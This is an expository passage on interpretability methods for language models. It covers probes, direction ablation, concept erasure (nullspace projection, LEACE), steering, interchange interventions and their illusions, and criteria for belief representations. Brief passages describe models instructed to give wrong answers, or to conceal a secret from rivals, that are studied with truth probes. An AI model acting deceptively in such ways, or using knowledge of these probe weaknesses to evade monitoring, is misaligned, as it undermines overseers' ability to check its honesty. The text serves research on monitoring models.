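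If models relied on the grammar that probes find, the models whose grammar probes recover best should make the fewest grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They measured how well three probes, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, recovered parse trees, and how often each model gave the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. None of the probes significantly predicted how often models preferred the acceptable sentence, and the structural probe explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only one was significantly linked to the probes' scores. That link may be a coincidence, because the scores of a control probe trained on word meanings correlated strongly with the models' scores on another of the 13.

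Agarwal and colleagues also compared probe results with behaviour within individual models. On some of the hardest tests, they checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that decides a pair, such as the link between subject and verb. Whether the probe found the link matched whether the model succeeded on that pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to a model's grammatical behaviour. But the models may still use the structure that the probes find, since these results are only correlations and models can differ in their behaviour for many other reasons.

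### Deleting one direction

The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction from each hidden state. If d is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and μ is the average hidden state, ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − [d·(h − μ)] d.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) replaces every state's value along the direction d with the average value. Many studies set it to zero instead. If the average is far from zero, this moves every state outside the normal range, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

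In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that deleting one direction usually leaves the concept in place, so the resulting change in performance does not show whether the model needs the concept. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it does, and no drop as evidence that it does not. Suppose the hidden state contains a label y twice, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, y). The fitted probe no longer works, but a refitted probe reads y from the second coordinate without any loss. If later layers read the first coordinate, the model fails even though the hidden state still contains y. If they read the second, performance does not drop even though the model depends entirely on y.

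The same thing happens to a lesser degree without an exact copy. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classes had means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and variances 1 and 9, and the best probe, (9, 1), had an AUROC of 0.93. After we delete that direction, a refitted probe still has an AUROC of 0.66 because the class means also differ along the remaining direction. Deleting the difference in means, (1, 1), brings every linear probe in this example to chance.

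Jiang proposes refitting the probe on the ablated states before interpreting any change in behaviour. He tested this on small four-layer transformers and recurrent networks with 128-dimensional hidden states. The models learned three formal tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 trained models, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its task accuracy when the direction was deleted, while the refitted probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000. The drop therefore measured how sensitive the model was to one direction and did not show how it would behave without the information.

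The deleted direction can also be a bad choice, because a probe trained on standardised features may point along an axis on which hidden states hardly vary. Jiang found a pretrained model whose probe direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting that direction reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent, which does not show whether the model used the concept.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

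Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, went beyond a single direction with iterative nullspace projection. They fit a probe, delete its direction, fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. If P_i is the projection that deletes what the i-th probe reads, the final state is

h′ = P_n … P_2 P_1 h.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. Erasure thus protects only against the kind of classifier used to check it, and a model's later layers may still recover the concept because they are nonlinear.

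In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this erasure to test what information a model uses. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. Accuracy was about 94 per cent when nothing was removed.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) |
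|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet erasing this information did not make BERT perform worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used it in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure. In this version of the test, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, still much less than erasing parts of speech did.

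The first row of the table is harder to interpret because erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from hidden states with 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties tested. With this erasure method, the drop in performance was no longer evidence that BERT used those two properties.

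### Erasing less with a closed formula

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows why so many rounds are unnecessary. No linear predictor trained with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. To erase a concept from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula in *LEACE* simplifies to

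h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ,

where δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference in means and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the discriminant direction. The discriminant measures how much of the concept a state contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along the difference in means.

In the two-dimensional example, δ = (2, 2) and w is proportional to (9, 1). The state (3, 1) has w·h = 28, and w·δ = 20, so we subtract 1.4 × (2, 2) and get (0.2, −1.8). Both class averages move to (0, 0). *LEACE* proves that no linear map with a constant shift can equalise the averages with a smaller average squared change to the states. Here that change is 3.8, compared with 7.0 for mean projection, which subtracts each state's orthogonal projection onto δ. Mean projection is simpler and also equalises the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single mean projection blocked linear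 classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection and disturbed the remaining information less.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT. Each cell gives the model's word-prediction accuracy after erasure, followed by a slash and its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, 45 types (%) | Part of speech, 12 types (%) |
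|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

The targeted methods again support the conclusion that BERT uses grammar, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 85 for iterative projection. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model and retrained part of it, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent. This is some evidence that losing the erased property caused the drop, although the retraining itself also raises accuracy.

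A probe's scores can carry information even when their averages are the same for true and false statements, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC. Suppose nine of ten true statements score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine of ten false ones score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the scores zero weight. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 90 per cent of the statements correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. A refit check should therefore include AUROC as well as the loss.

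If erasure is complete and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model did not depend on what linear probes could read at that layer and token. It may still use the concept in a nonlinear form or get it elsewhere. For example, erasing truth at the full stop of "Madrid is in Peru." leaves the hidden states at "Madrid" and "Peru" untouched, and later layers can compare them again. *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at every layer in turn, which blocks many of these other routes but also changes the model more.

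### What erasure cost in Jiang's models

Jiang also used iterative projection inside the running models. He measured the damage as a relative drop,

(original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance),

so a value of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. On the tasks with ones and permutations, deleting a single direction had cost at most 0.05 by this measure. Erasing the whole subspace cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and model design, while random subspaces of equal size cost less than 0.04. The contrast may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because an appendix lists single-direction drops of 19 and 32 per cent for two of the designs on the task with ones.

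Two pretrained models gave similar results after fine-tuning on the task with ones. Erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M, a recurrent model. Erasing random subspaces with the same number of directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Refitted probes still had accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64, above the chance level of 0.5, so the erasure was incomplete, and Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The difference between targeted and random erasure was smaller on the bracket task, where deleting 256 random directions already lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

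These results are good evidence that ablating a single direction can miss information a model depends on, but they are less informative about truth or deception in a chat model. The models in this single-author preprint are small, and results varied a lot between training runs. The probe's label is also the answer the model has to give, so the last layers must contain it in some form. A chat model, by contrast, can summarise or translate a statement without representing whether it is true. Even in Jiang's tasks, one recurrent model performed no worse after erasure had brought the probe close to chance.

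Jiang also found that the best layer for reading a concept was not the layer where deletion did the most damage. For brackets, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Testing only the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore miss the layers where the model is most sensitive to deletion.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

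A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B, using Bürger and colleagues' truth probe. They instructed the model to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements and used a sparse autoencoder to break its hidden states into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

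The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top features. Deleting 16 of these shared features changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and deleting 54 changed it on 27 per cent. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features affected the probe's score more than the shared features did, so a big change in a probe's score does not imply a big change in the model's behaviour.

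Part of this result follows from the selection, because the shared features had to rank highly for their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. Deletion also mostly pushed the model towards saying "False" rather than making it honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

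### Adding a direction

Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour, rather than whether the model can do without it. It replaces h with

h′ = h + αΔd,

where Δ is the average gap between the two classes along d and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average false statement gets the same value along d as the average true one. *Steering the Language Axis* compares the result with steps of equal length in random directions, which shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

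If a moderate step along a direction makes the model start to accept false statements, and random steps do nothing, the model's answers are sensitive to that direction. This doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction to answer, especially if the effect requires a step much larger than the natural gap between classes. The result also depends on how answers are scored. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers models along a direction for correct answers and counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with the right reference answers than with the wrong ones, so a change in wording could count as a change in truthfulness.

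A failed steering test is even harder to interpret. The step may be too small, the layer too late, or the probe's direction good for classification but poor for steering, as Marks and Tegmark found with logistic regression. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu tried steering with a direction from which the secret bit could be read perfectly. Adding it did not make the model tell rivals the truth more often in 1,000 trials, but the steps were at most 8.6 per cent as long as a typical hidden state.

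A probe may also read a symptom that can't be used to control its cause. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer to a logic question would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's stated confidence. Kirin then tried to improve the answers by steering along probe directions and by training a small adapter to respond to a direction, but neither method worked. If the probe partly detects that a question is hard, moving the hidden state along the probe's direction will not make the question easier. Kirin does not claim that the model uses the signal.

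Researchers can make steering more effective by choosing directions that strongly influence later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts linear probes to the directions that most affect the rest of the computation. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17 per cent for a Llama model to 118 per cent for a Gemma model, while median classification accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Ordinary probes thus gain a little accuracy from directions that hardly affect what the model does.

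### Swapping a component between two inputs

Instead of deleting a value or adding a fixed amount, researchers can copy the value from another input. Let h_b be the hidden state for a base sentence, "Madrid is in Peru", and h_s the state for a source sentence, "Lima is in Peru". If the rows of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

h_b′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b).

The swap replaces the k chosen components of the base state with those of the source and leaves the rest unchanged. If these components encode whether a statement is true, the model should now judge the statement about Madrid to be true. It should still answer "Madrid" when asked which city the statement mentions. If that answer changes too, the swap has transferred more than the statement's truth value.

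Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns R by gradient descent. Researchers first write a simple algorithm they think the model follows, such as "look up the city's country, compare it with the country in the sentence, and report whether they match". Training then adjusts R so that swapping the chosen components changes the model's output in the same way that swapping the corresponding variable changes the algorithm's output. The score is the share of held-out swaps that produce the predicted output. A high score supports the algorithm as a description of the model at that layer. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that the variable is in another layer, is spread over more than k directions, or has a nonlinear form.

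Copying an entire hidden state is a weaker test because the state contains everything the model has computed at that point, so the test can't isolate one concept. In the fine-tuned Mamba model, Jiang copied the state at the token where the model gives its answer, one layer before the end, from a source input to another input. This moved the score for the source input's answer 97.5 per cent of the way to its value in the source run, so the copied state was nearly sufficient to determine the answer. Deleting any single direction at that layer had no clear effect.

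After copying whole states, Mehrafarin and Konstas tried changing only a state's direction. For each question, they averaged the reasoning states that produced a correct answer when copied, and subtracted half the average of the states that did not. They then rotated the model's last hidden state before an immediate answer to point in the resulting direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent, above the 69 per cent it reached by reasoning in writing. But this method requires knowing in advance which states lead to the right answer, and the direction may contain part of that answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent, so they found no general direction for solving a task.

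### Success through a dormant pathway

Jiang objects that an intervention can fail to remove the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov and others, 2023) describes a different failure, in which a swap changes the output exactly as predicted, but through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally.

A toy model with three coordinates shows how a swap can mislead. Let x be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let the hidden state be h = (x, 0, x), and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The model uses only the third coordinate to distinguish true from false statements, because the first does not affect the output and the second is always zero. Replacing a false statement's component along (1, 1, 0) with that of a true statement changes the state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 2 − 1 = +1, the correct output for a true statement.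 This seems to show that the model reads truth along (1, 1, 0), but that direction excludes the third coordinate.

Deleting the same direction would be just as misleading, because it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output always zero. Splitting the direction into its two coordinates can reveal the problem. Swapping either coordinate alone changes nothing, because later layers ignore the first and the second is zero for both statements. Another warning sign is that the swapped state has a second coordinate of 1, which never occurs in an ordinary run.

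Makelov and others reported that this also happens in real language models, including on a factual recall task. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and others had trained and evaluated the swaps. If a model spreads a concept over several directions, the parts of a correct answer may also do little on their own, so a failed split test is a reason for further checks but doesn't settle whether the result is an illusion. Both sides accept that the conditions under which a swap succeeds need examining, and the toy example shows that the output alone doesn't identify the pathway.

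### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search only rotates the space of hidden states before it swaps components. Because models may represent variables nonlinearly, researchers could allow any invertible function f instead. They would compute f(h_b) and f(h_s), swap some coordinates, and apply the inverse of f to get a hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and others, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can then be matched to any algorithm, which makes the test trivial.

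To see why, suppose each input produces a different hidden state. An unrestricted f can then give every state its own code and call one part of that code "truth". Swapping the "truth" part between two codes creates a new code, which f can assign to any unused hidden state that gives the required output. The map works perfectly, but all the organisation comes from f. Sutter and others also showed this in practice, with maps that achieved perfect scores on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

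Pimentel, who made the earlier argument about complex probes, co-wrote this paper, and the problem is similar. Researchers who use a nonlinear map need a reason to believe in that particular form and should report the map's score on an untrained network. A linear map is also a restriction, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the model represents the concept linearly.

### Interventions on an adapted model

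Adapter probes read an altered model, so the results of deletion tests on that model may not hold for the original. If deleting the probe's direction changes the adapted model's answers, the adapted model uses that direction. The original model may not use it, since training the adapters may have created the direction, or connected it to the output, while fitting the labels. A null result doesn't transfer either, because the adapters may have moved the concept away from the direction the original model relies on.

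To test the direction in the original model, researchers can switch off the adapters and keep the probe's weights w. They should first refit only the constant b and check whether w still separates true from false statements in the original hidden states. If it doesn't, the adapter probe has not found a direction for truth in the original model. If it does, they can delete, add or swap the direction at the same layer of the original model, and compare the effect with those of random directions and of a probe fitted to that model from the start. They should also apply the refit check here.

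A series of intermediate models can show where the effect comes from. Scaling the adapters by a factor s between 0 and 1 turns each adapted matrix into

W + s(α/r)BA,

so s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the adapted one. If the direction changes behaviour only when s is close to 1, the adapters are probably responsible. Depth matters as well. A probe near the end of the model, like the one by Obeso and colleagues, leaves only the last few layers to use whatever it finds at that token.

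Researchers who use a question-answering adapter have to distinguish what the answering model relies on from what the target model relies on. If they delete a direction from the target's states and the answering model no longer reports that the target believes a statement, the answering model relied on that direction. To find out whether the target also relies on it, they have to delete the direction while the target is running and see whether the target's answers change.

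### Representation and belief

Even a direction that the model uses may not represent what its label suggests. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for when part of a model represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probes address the first criterion, and interventions address the second.

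The third criterion adds the idea of error. Suppose a model puts a popular misconception on the "true" side of its direction and answers accordingly. This is a mistake if the direction represents truth, but correct if it represents what people commonly believe. Causal tests alone can't tell these interpretations apart, because the direction affects the answer in both cases. Researchers also need statements on which truth and common belief differ, and a reason to call one of the two outcomes an error.

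Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for when a representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy requires the supposed beliefs to be right often enough on subjects where the model is expected to do well. Coherence requires them to be consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives "Madrid is in Spain" a probability of 0.9 should give its negation about 0.1. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, and use requires the model's output to depend on it.

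No single standard is enough. A probe trained with contrast-consistent search may look coherent only because its training rewards coherence, even if it tracks a stranger's opinion. The transfer tests help assess uniformity, which a probe lacks if it works on facts about cities but not on sycophantic answers. A direction can satisfy the standard of use without controlling anything like a belief. Suppose steering makes a model call "Madrid is in Peru" true, but the model still says that Madrid is the capital of Spain and recommends flying to Spain to see it. The direction then controls the model's verdict on that sentence but not its other answers about where Madrid is.
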